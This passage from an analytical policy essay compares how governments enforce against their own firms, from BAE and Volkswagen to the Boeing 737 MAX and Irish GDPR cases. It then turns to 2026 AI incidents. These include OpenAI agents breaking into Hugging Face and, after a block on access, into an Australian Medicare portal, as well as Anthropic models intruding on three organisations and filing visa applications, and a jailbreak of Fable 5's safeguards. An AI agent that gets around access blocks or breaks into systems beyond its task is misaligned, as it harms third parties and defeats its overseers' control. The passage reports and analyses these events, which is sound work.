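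Britain is a party to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, a 1997 treaty in which the OECD's members, mostly rich countries, and some other states agreed to make foreign bribery a crime. Under Article 5, as Luskin and Vuona quote it, investigation and prosecution "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest". Nor may they be influenced by the possible effect on relations with another state or the identity of the people or companies involved. A prosecutor may still drop a case because the evidence is poor, but not to save an export order.

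Article 5 does not list national security among the forbidden considerations, although a foreign government's threat is hard to separate from relations with that government. Two campaign groups sued Wardle and won in the High Court in April 2008, but the House of Lords reversed the decision in July. The Lords held that he had been entitled to weigh the risk to British lives, and they did not settle what Article 5 means in such a case.

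Wardle's statement is weak evidence about his motives, because Article 5 gave him a strong reason not to mention exports. The order of events is stronger evidence. Officials continued the investigation after hearing BAE's commercial argument in 2005, but stopped after the threat to counter-terrorism cooperation in 2006. This only partly supports the official account, because the Saudi threat also covered the fighters. Saudi Arabia signed a contract for 72 of them, worth about £4.4 billion, in September 2007.

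American prosecutors opened their own inquiry in June 2007. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiring to make false statements to the US government, and paid $400 million. In Britain it admitted only an accounting offence over a radar sale to Tanzania, in a settlement worth £30 million. BAE did a lot of business with the Pentagon, so it could not risk ignoring American prosecutors. But American arms makers compete with BAE for Saudi orders, so the United States had something to gain from prosecuting it.

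Saudi Arabia used its position as a customer to demand less enforcement, the reverse of the host-state threats in the previous section. A foreign government that was a major customer of an AI developer could put similar pressure on the developer's home state, particularly if it valued the product more than it feared the harm.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen, Germany's largest carmaker, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut nitrogen oxide pollution mainly during them. American regulators exposed the software, though only roughly 480,000 of the cars were in the United States and about 2.4 million were in Germany.

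European officials had reason to be suspicious by 2011, when the European Commission's research centre published road measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides in traffic than in the laboratory. The measurements didn't prove that any company was cheating, since a car can pass an undemanding test legitimately and still pollute on the road. But they gave Germany's vehicle regulator, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), grounds to investigate further, and European law already banned software that weakened emissions controls in normal driving.

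In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of two Volkswagen models, one of which had emitted up to 35 times the US limit. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed the company for an explanation, and California retested cars that Volkswagen claimed to have repaired. When the regulators refused to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests on 3 September 2015. The EPA announced the cheating on 18 September, and Germany's vehicle regulator, the KBA, ordered a recall there on 15 October.

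The penalties differed even more than the dates. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of a much larger programme to buy back cars and compensate owners. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in June 2018, for cars sold worldwide.

Favouritism towards a home firm is an obvious explanation, since Volkswagen is a huge employer and the German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of its voting shares. Concern for foreign revenue fits less well. More than a fifth of the cars were on German roads and Germans were breathing the exhaust, so even a government that counted only harm at home had good reason to investigate.

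The law also explains much of the difference between how Germany and the United States treated Volkswagen. German law capped the fine itself at €10 million, and nearly all of the €1 billion was profit that prosecutors took back. American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car. European approval relied on laboratory tests that carmakers paid testing companies to run, and a car approved in one EU country could be sold in all of them, so no one else had much reason to check. In December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the UK, the countries that had approved the group's cars, for failing to penalize Volkswagen. Luxembourg and the UK were not protecting a national champion, so the European system was partly at fault.

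American zeal may also have been self-interested, since US carmakers sold few diesel cars. However, in December 2023 US authorities announced a settlement in which Cummins, an engine maker in Indiana, would pay $1.675 billion over similar devices in pickup trucks. Those trucks polluted American air, so the case shows that the United States will punish a home firm for harm at home, but not how it would treat harm abroad.

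### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software, responding to false readings from a faulty sensor, had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing's home regulator, ordered new instructions for pilots on 7 November. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its working life if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

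An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Regulators then stopped flights in this order:

| Regulator | Stopped flights | Allowed flights again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | February 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
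| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

On 11 March the FAA assured other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. Two days later it grounded the aircraft, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two accidents. The home regulator was among the last to stop flights and the first to allow them again, as one would expect from the argument about home states.

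But the gap was only two days, and Canada waited just as long. Canada was not Boeing's home state, and its officials also cited the satellite data, so the FAA's demand for evidence may have been sincere. China, which moved early, had its own interests at stake because it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner.

The four months between the crashes are more troubling. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's certification, and the public learned of the December estimate only when a congressional committee released it a year later. The officials who knew most about the danger therefore also had a national manufacturer to protect. Foreign revenue might have influenced them, since foreign airlines operated about four fifths of the fleet. They may also have believed that trained pilots could handle the fault until the new software was ready. Or they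 may have lacked expertise, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

An earlier case counts against the revenue explanation. In January 2013, after two battery failures that killed nobody, the FAA grounded Boeing's new 787. Two Japanese airlines had stopped flying theirs hours before, but the FAA was the first regulator to order a grounding. Only six of the 50 aircraft in service belonged to an American airline, so an even larger share of the business was foreign. Grounding 50 aircraft is cheaper than grounding nearly 400, but the FAA's speed is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to endanger Boeing's exports.

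### Ireland and the technology companies

Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and many other technology companies run their European business from Ireland. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since May 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases against it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore leads cases against these companies on behalf of people throughout the EU.

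Complaints filed when the GDPR took effect allow a rough comparison of how quickly regulators acted. In May 2018 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Google and Facebook were forcing users to consent to the use of their data. France's regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019. It could take the case itself because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. The Irish regulator did not circulate a draft decision on Facebook until October 2021, and the final decision came around the start of 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint. The cross-border procedure accounts for only about the last 14 months of that time.

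National regulators can object to an Irish draft. If they and the Irish cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, decides by vote, and Ireland has to comply. The Board has used this power several times:

- On WhatsApp in 2021, the Irish draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million.
- In the Facebook case, the Irish draft accepted Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising. The Board rejected it, and the fines for Facebook and a parallel Instagram case came to €390 million.
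- On Meta's transfers of data to the United States in 2023, the Irish draft proposed no fine. The Board required one, and it came to €1.2 billion.

The Board also told the Irish regulator to open a further investigation of Meta. The regulator sued, arguing that the Board lacked the power to do this, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025. In urgent cases, another country's regulator can act alone for a limited time. Norway did so in July 2023, when it banned Meta from using behavioural advertising on Norwegian users for three months. In October, the Board had the ban extended across the European Economic Area.

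The Irish case can show how a regulator behaves when its country gains jobs and taxes from a company and foreigners bear most of the harm. The delays and low draft fines are consistent with that part of the argument, but they could also be the result of a small regulator facing expensive lawsuits over untested law. Because Ireland is not the home state of these companies, the case is not evidence about the effects of national champions, military rivalry or shareholders' profits.

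The drafts don't prove that Ireland's fines were too low. The other regulators mostly come from countries that bear the harm and get little of the tax, so by the same reasoning they may want fines that are too high. The right amount could lie in between. Still, the Board is one of the few arrangements under which outsiders can see what the lead regulator would have done alone and then change it.

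### The claim that Europe over-enforces

Many American officials and companies think the real problem is excessive enforcement by host states. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues this in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*. It says American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines while accounting for only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications technology services.

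The article does not explain which years or fines the 83% covers, but the number is believable. The ten largest GDPR fines on American companies up to the end of 2024 total about €4.2 billion, roughly 70% of the little under €6 billion in all GDPR fines to that point. Meta and its subsidiaries received about €2.8 billion of the €4.2 billion, so the figure depends heavily on one company's conduct. Ireland imposed three quarters of the €4.2 billion, even though it has more to lose than any other European country by driving American companies away. The Board, however, forced some of those fines up.

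The 10% import figure is the wrong comparison for GDPR fines. The fines also fall on European companies, including hospitals, shops and banks, while import figures leave out everything that European companies supply at home. Import figures also miss much of what American companies sell in Europe. When a French business buys advertising from Meta's Irish subsidiary, the sale takes place inside the EU. Part of the money may later reach the United States as payment for intellectual property, which trade statistics record in a different category. People pay nothing for Facebook or Google Search, so their use hardly appears in trade figures, even though the companies collect most of the data from it.

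A better denominator would be each country's share of the personal data that companies process in the EU, weighted by sensitivity. American companies' share would probably be far above 10%, though nobody seems to have measured it. The law also allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, so large companies would pay most of the money even if regulators were even-handed.

ITIF's two percentages alone can neither show bias nor rule it out. Showing it would take the kind of test that Luskin and Vuona applied to bribery, here comparing American and European companies of similar size that broke the same rule, affected similar numbers of people and cooperated to the same extent. The threshold model in the previous section gives a reason to expect some bias.

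### Evidence about foreign revenue itself

Most of these cases could show that regulators favoured home firms, but not that foreign revenue was the reason. A regulator that went easy on domestic companies because they employ voters would produce the same gap in bribery penalties and the same slowness over Volkswagen. Ireland comes closer to showing an effect of foreign revenue, since it had a financial stake in business done with people elsewhere, but its stake was in the jobs and taxes that foreign companies provided. The FAA's treatment of Boeing's 787 suggests that it did not favour the company.

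In the BAE case, the company asked officials to consider an export order, and the customer threatened to cancel it. Officials resisted the first appeal and ended the inquiry only when the threat extended to security. The case shows that foreign revenue can create pressure, but not that revenue alone was enough to end the inquiry.

American bribery policy offers plainer evidence, because politicians said openly that they were worried about lost business. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) traces how complaints from exporters led Congress to soften the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1988, and contributed to the OECD anti-bribery convention and the 1998 amendments that let prosecutors charge more foreign companies. Enforcement was sparse for two decades, with only 52 actions by the end of 2000, then grew rapidly. One explanation is that the United States was more willing to enforce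 the law once it could also charge its exporters' foreign rivals. Other governments were doing little. Luskin and Vuona cite OECD data showing that as late as 2016, 21 parties to the convention had never punished anyone for foreign bribery.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to start no new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) for 180 days, except where the Attorney General allowed one. He also ordered a review of existing cases. His stated aim was to stop enforcement that "makes American companies less competitive". Luskin and Vuona regard that consideration as contrary to Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. In April prosecutors dropped charges against two former Cognizant executives who were about to go on trial. The department resumed enforcement in June under guidelines that require prosecutors to consider whether a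 bribe deprived an identifiable American company of business. A bribe by an American exporter that harmed only foreigners would rank low on that test.

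## How governments have acted against their own AI developers

The bribery guidelines apply to American exporters of every kind. Governments have had much less time to deal with AI than with bribery. Outside China, almost all the compulsory steps they have publicly taken against their own frontier AI developers seem to be American, and the earliest came in 2023.

In March 2023 a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. By 13 July the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand. According to The Indian Express, the agency was examining the company's security practices and asked how it handled personal data and developed its models. The FTC does not seem to have announced an order, a settlement or an end to the inquiry. Italy, where OpenAI is not based, had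 ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March, 15 weeks before the American demand became public.

In the 2026 incidents, the developers' own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) caused the damage. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and later that month OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

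Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model under test had filled in visa applications on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An official said in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) that the department processed none of them and found no damage to its systems.

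The table sets out these events and two others, with the number of days between public disclosure and the first compulsory step.

| Event and developer | When it happened | Public disclosure | First known inquiry | First compulsory step | Days | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak (OpenAI) | 20 March 2023 | 24 March 2023 | Not known | By 13 July 2023 | 111 | None announced |
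| Teenager's suicide after using ChatGPT (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Not known | 11 September 2025 | 16 | None yet, state lawsuits pending |
| Way around Fable 5's safeguards (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Before 12 June | 12 June 2026 | 0 | Export restriction, lifted 30 June |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | FTC, summer 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 76 | None announced |
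| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | FTC, summer 2026; states by 4 August | 14 October 2026 | 90 | None announced |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August 2026 | 9 October 2026 | White House task force, by 9 October | 14 October 2026 | 5 | None announced |

Some of these intervals are rough. The FTC's demands of 14 October cover safety incidents in general, so treating them as the response to each incident is an assumption. The five-day interval for the visa applications is probably a coincidence, since FTC staff must have drafted most of the demand before Anthropic's disclosure. The 16-day interval in 2025 runs from a lawsuit by the boy's parents to FTC orders requiring OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about chatbots and children. The FTC issued those orders under its power to study an industry, and a study need not lead to a case.

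The developers' own delays were sometimes longer than the government's. Anthropic disclosed its first stray visa application more than four months after it happened, and announced the three break-ins at least three months after the earliest one, though it may not have noticed either incident immediately.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the agency took its early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to an anonymous source with knowledge of the inquiry. If so, the Hugging Face breach did not prompt the inquiry, and the FTC took about twelve weeks or more to reach a compulsory demand. The source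 may have wanted to make the agency look alert.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands the next day. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both developers had used to analyse incidents.

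Infobae reported that by 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. No order, settlement or charge seems to have become public in the following month. The federal investigation has therefore reached the second step on the list of enforcement steps.

It's not obvious how consumer law applies to a break-in. The FTC has to show an unfair or deceptive practice that injures consumers, but Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. The FTC may find it easier to argue that a developer misled the public about its safeguards, which would explain why the agency asked for marketing materials. Prosecutors could instead use the main federal computer-crime statute, but most of its offences require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove if no employee told the agents to attack.

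Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has said that reviews of the logs showed the systems were carrying out instructions. That view could help the government, because a developer can't easily blame the systems if they did what somebody told them to do.

The FTC could also act for people abroad. Since 2006, its power over unfair and deceptive practices has explicitly covered foreign commerce when the important conduct takes place in the United States, even if the injured consumers live elsewhere. The remedies include compensation for foreign victims, so if the FTC ignored foreign consumers whom an AI developer had deceived, that would be its choice. By contrast, Congress excluded foreign buyers from the Sherman Act's protection against export cartels.

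### The states

In the US, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach by 4 August, 19 days after its disclosure, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026).

Their lawsuits so far concern a different harm. On 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, seeking $2 billion (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). Florida had already sued the company over what it called a defective product. Courts do not seem to have decided any of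 these cases yet.

A U.S. state such as Oregon gets little of OpenAI's profit, so its incentive to act against the company is much the same as that of a foreign country where OpenAI operates. Unlike a foreign government, it can sue in an American court, and OpenAI has to obey the judgment.

The federal government can still limit the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The October suits mostly avoid such challenges because the attorneys general relied on consumer protection laws that apply to any product.

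### The White House's voluntary approach

The Trump administration had largely left AI companies alone, citing the need to win a race with China. A week before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House, with Ferguson present. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal penalties, so it doesn't count as action against a developer. It might help the FTC later, because the agency often treats a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A company that announced an audit and never held one could face a deception claim.

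On 4 October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson helps lead it. Its first known act was a response to Anthropic's visa applications. In a statement Axios reported on 9 October, the task force told all AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents, which it called a national security obligation. Aydogan noted that the task force named no penalty for failing to comply.

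The task force's leaders warned the following week that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Yet they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Clayton cited the visa applications in an interview as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026), which suggests that reporting was not already a legal duty. The statement of 9 October looks more like a strong request than a legal order, though the people making it have other ways of making trouble for a company.

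The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which would be up in mid-February 2027 if the period began with the October meeting. On 3 December its members and the signatories agreed on dates for the accord:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
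- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The White House's statement, as CNA (2026) reported it, sets no consequence for missing a deadline. An external auditor could still help a regulator later if the auditor keeps good records and the regulator can get them. The accord is an agreement with American companies about American oversight, and its milestones don't require auditors to share their findings with foreign governments.

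### The June export controls on Anthropic

The federal government had acted very differently earlier in the year. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, three days after the company published its safety report on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and given Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a limited group that used it largely for cybersecurity.

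The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Checking people who logged in directly would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a customer's foreign staff could also reach the models through software that the customer had integrated with them.

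The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts because the government has not published its technical evidence.

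#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without prior public rule-making, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had applied export controls to the use of an AI model, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Rozenshtein, who was writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for this.

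The weaknesses in Commerce's letter were easier to see once Bloomberg had published it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted people from everywhere. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

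Using a model may not even count as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

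The department could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on a large collection of answers, known as distillation, so access gradually transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this doubtful. The rules exclude compiled software from the provision on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein took as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the question may stay open until the department tries again.

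#### Speed and political motives

The department could act quickly because it skipped several checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that oversees export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that the rules didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share new models with the government under a voluntary scheme Trump set up in early June. At the time of the hearing, the bureau had added nobody to its main export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, so it was not enforcing export controls strictly in general.

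Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the government. In February, after a disagreement over military uses of Claude, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk. Those measures punished a supplier over the terms of its business with the government, so they are not enforcement against harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the June directive to celebrate the earlier break with the company. Anthropic has since warned investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

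Hostility probably isn't the whole explanation. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Anthropic received an order instead of a request, but according to Sacks it had refused a request first, which could explain the difference.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them.

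#### The cost in foreign sales

Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for the sales it lost. It told investors that the government's February actions might cause material revenue losses, and it warned mainly of damage to its reputation from the June controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The company's accounts give a rough upper limit. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research page, lists revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion for the third. Together with the first quarter's $4.7 billion, these figures match the nine-month total in the amended prospectus. At the second quarter's average rate, 18 days of revenue comes to about $2.3 billion. If a third came from abroad, as in 2025, foreign revenue for the period was about $760 million, or about $1.1 billion at the third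 quarter's higher rate.

The actual loss must have been much smaller, because the two models had been on sale for only a few days and many customers would have gone back to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. Any customers who left for good would add to the loss later, but the quarterly totals can't show that part separately.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the lasting damage was to foreign customers' trust. They point to the Chinese company Z.ai, which released a freely downloadable model the day after the directive and advertised access without borders, and to a Japanese developer that promised customers no risk of export controls. They see these launches as responses to the directive. The advertising may have been, but training a frontier model takes much longer than a day.

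#### What the directive implies about the home state

The directive is strong evidence against the idea that the United States generally hesitates to sacrifice AI exports. Commerce chose a measure aimed at foreign customers and applied it within days of a launch, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The planned share sale added to the pressure on the company to settle, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*.

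The order is much weaker evidence that the United States protects foreigners, because the Commerce Department treated them as the source of the danger. It is therefore consistent with a government that considers only effects on its own citizens. The order also left Americans free, in principle, to keep using a model that might harm people in other countries.

Concern about markets abroad may have helped to end the controls. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a quick resolution because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. When he lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Neither statement shows that lost exports were the deciding reason for ending the controls, and Anthropic had also made some concessions by then.

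### Canada, France and China

In 2026, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, presumably in Canadian dollars. The same government would have to approve any new rules for the company, and if it holds shares, it will lose money when a rule reduces Cohere's profit. The government has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Canada also joined a French-led declaration on sharing information about AI incidents, which Cohere endorsed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such statements would never work without regulators to follow up.

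No Canadian authority seems to have taken a compulsory step against Cohere, which is Canadian, although the country's privacy commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023. This difference is weak evidence of favouritism, because Cohere sells mainly to businesses, handles far fewer consumers' conversations than OpenAI, and has had no publicly known incident as serious as the ones in the table.

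France has a similar stake in Mistral, since the state investment bank Bpifrance joined the company's first funding round in 2023. Later that year France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead, but the final act contained binding rules. France's position is evidence that a home government may try to weaken a law before anyone can enforce it, though France's stated aim was to let European companies catch up with American ones, which is closer to rivalry than to protecting Mistral's existing sales.

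The European Commission is now responsible for enforcing these rules against Mistral, a power it gained only on 2 August 2026. Neither the Commission nor any French authority appears to have taken a public compulsory step against Mistral over the safety of its models. The arrangement could eventually be a good test of favouritism, because the same officials will apply the same rules to Mistral and its American rivals.

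In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering an AI service to the public. Developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine a provider or suspend its service. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite this system to argue that strict oversight at home is compatible with a fast-growing industry, and they label most of China's rules "enforced". The label shows which rules are in operation, but Graylin and Rosenwasser do not say how often the regulator has refused a model or punished a developer, which would be better evidence of enforcement.

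China probably does more than any other home state, measured by compulsory steps. But its assessments cover political content as well as safety, so some of this activity protects the government more than the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI also exempt services not offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer that offers a model only to foreigners can skip the filing it would need at home. This resembles the exemptions for export cartels, although China may have meant only to spare research and industrial uses.

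### Whether the United States has been slow

The FTC issued a compulsory demand 90 days after the Hugging Face breach was disclosed, which is not slow for an investigation. The same step took 111 days after the ChatGPT leak in 2023. American regulators took about 16 months after the road tests to expose Volkswagen, and Irish regulators took more than three years to draft their Facebook decision.

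Aviation regulators are a harsher comparison. They grounded the 737 MAX within three days of its second crash, but they had emergency powers designed for the purpose, and hundreds of people had died. In June, the US Commerce Department acted about as fast against an AI developer, with less evidence of actual harm.

The government's record looks worse if the standard is preventing a repeat. By early December, 141 days after the disclosure, no federal agency had publicly restricted OpenAI's internal tests or penalised the company. OpenAI's agents escaped its testing safeguards several times over those months, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. OpenAI imposed pauses on itself, but it could decide when to end them.

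The dates support the claim that the US government investigated at an ordinary pace and left prevention mostly to the companies. None of this proves the broader claim of under-enforcement, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much harm federal action would have prevented or what that action would have cost.

Rivalry with China has the most direct support among the possible reasons, because the administration itself gave it as the reason for leaving AI alone. However, officials may use a rival as an excuse. The June controls also fit this explanation poorly, since they shut down an American developer's best models while Chinese developers carried on.

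Gaps in the law explain part of the delay. Federal law has no general system for approving or halting frontier models, and neither consumer law nor computer-crime law is well suited to an accident during a test. But the government stretched export law in June, so a determined administration might have found a law to use in July. Export controls would have been an odd choice for the Hugging Face breach, since a ban on foreign users would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from repeating the test.

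Officials also seem to have lacked information. The State Department had received 20 of the visa applications through its own website, and it apparently learned where they came from only when Anthropic told it. Technical staff might have traced them sooner. A lack of expertise can explain why investigating the larger incidents takes time, but the FTC needed no special expertise to ask for documents in August.

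Lobbying may have influenced how the US government treated AI developers, but this is hard to show. According to US election filings, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund that supports Trump, while Anthropic was quarrelling with the administration. The government's treatment of the two companies in June is consistent with that difference, but in October the FTC sent both of them demands on the same day.

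Officials' statements have also made it harder to argue that they sincerely see little risk. Clayton said in October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and Ferguson has said that AI companies should answer for the harm their products do. They may have thought differently in the spring, before the incidents became public.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI, including models, chips and data-centre equipment, which is some evidence that the government values foreign revenue. But no public document or statement links export promotion to a decision to delay or drop a case against a developer. The one time the government clearly had to choose, it gave up foreign sales. OpenAI's foreign revenue is unknown, so nobody can check whether agencies treat a developer more gently when it earns more abroad.

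The American cases also provide little evidence of how the government weighs harm to foreigners. Hugging Face, the State Department and the children in the states' lawsuits are all in the United States, so even a government that ignored harm abroad would have had reason to act for them. The case of the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health portal is a better test because the victim is abroad.

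## How Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up figures on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI had given the agent questions about medical spending, and when the website blocked its access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the block. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI said it was evaluating the model at the time, so the breach came from internal deployment.

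Most of the detail about what followed comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the early part of this timeline from these messages, in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
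|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident | 92 |
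| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
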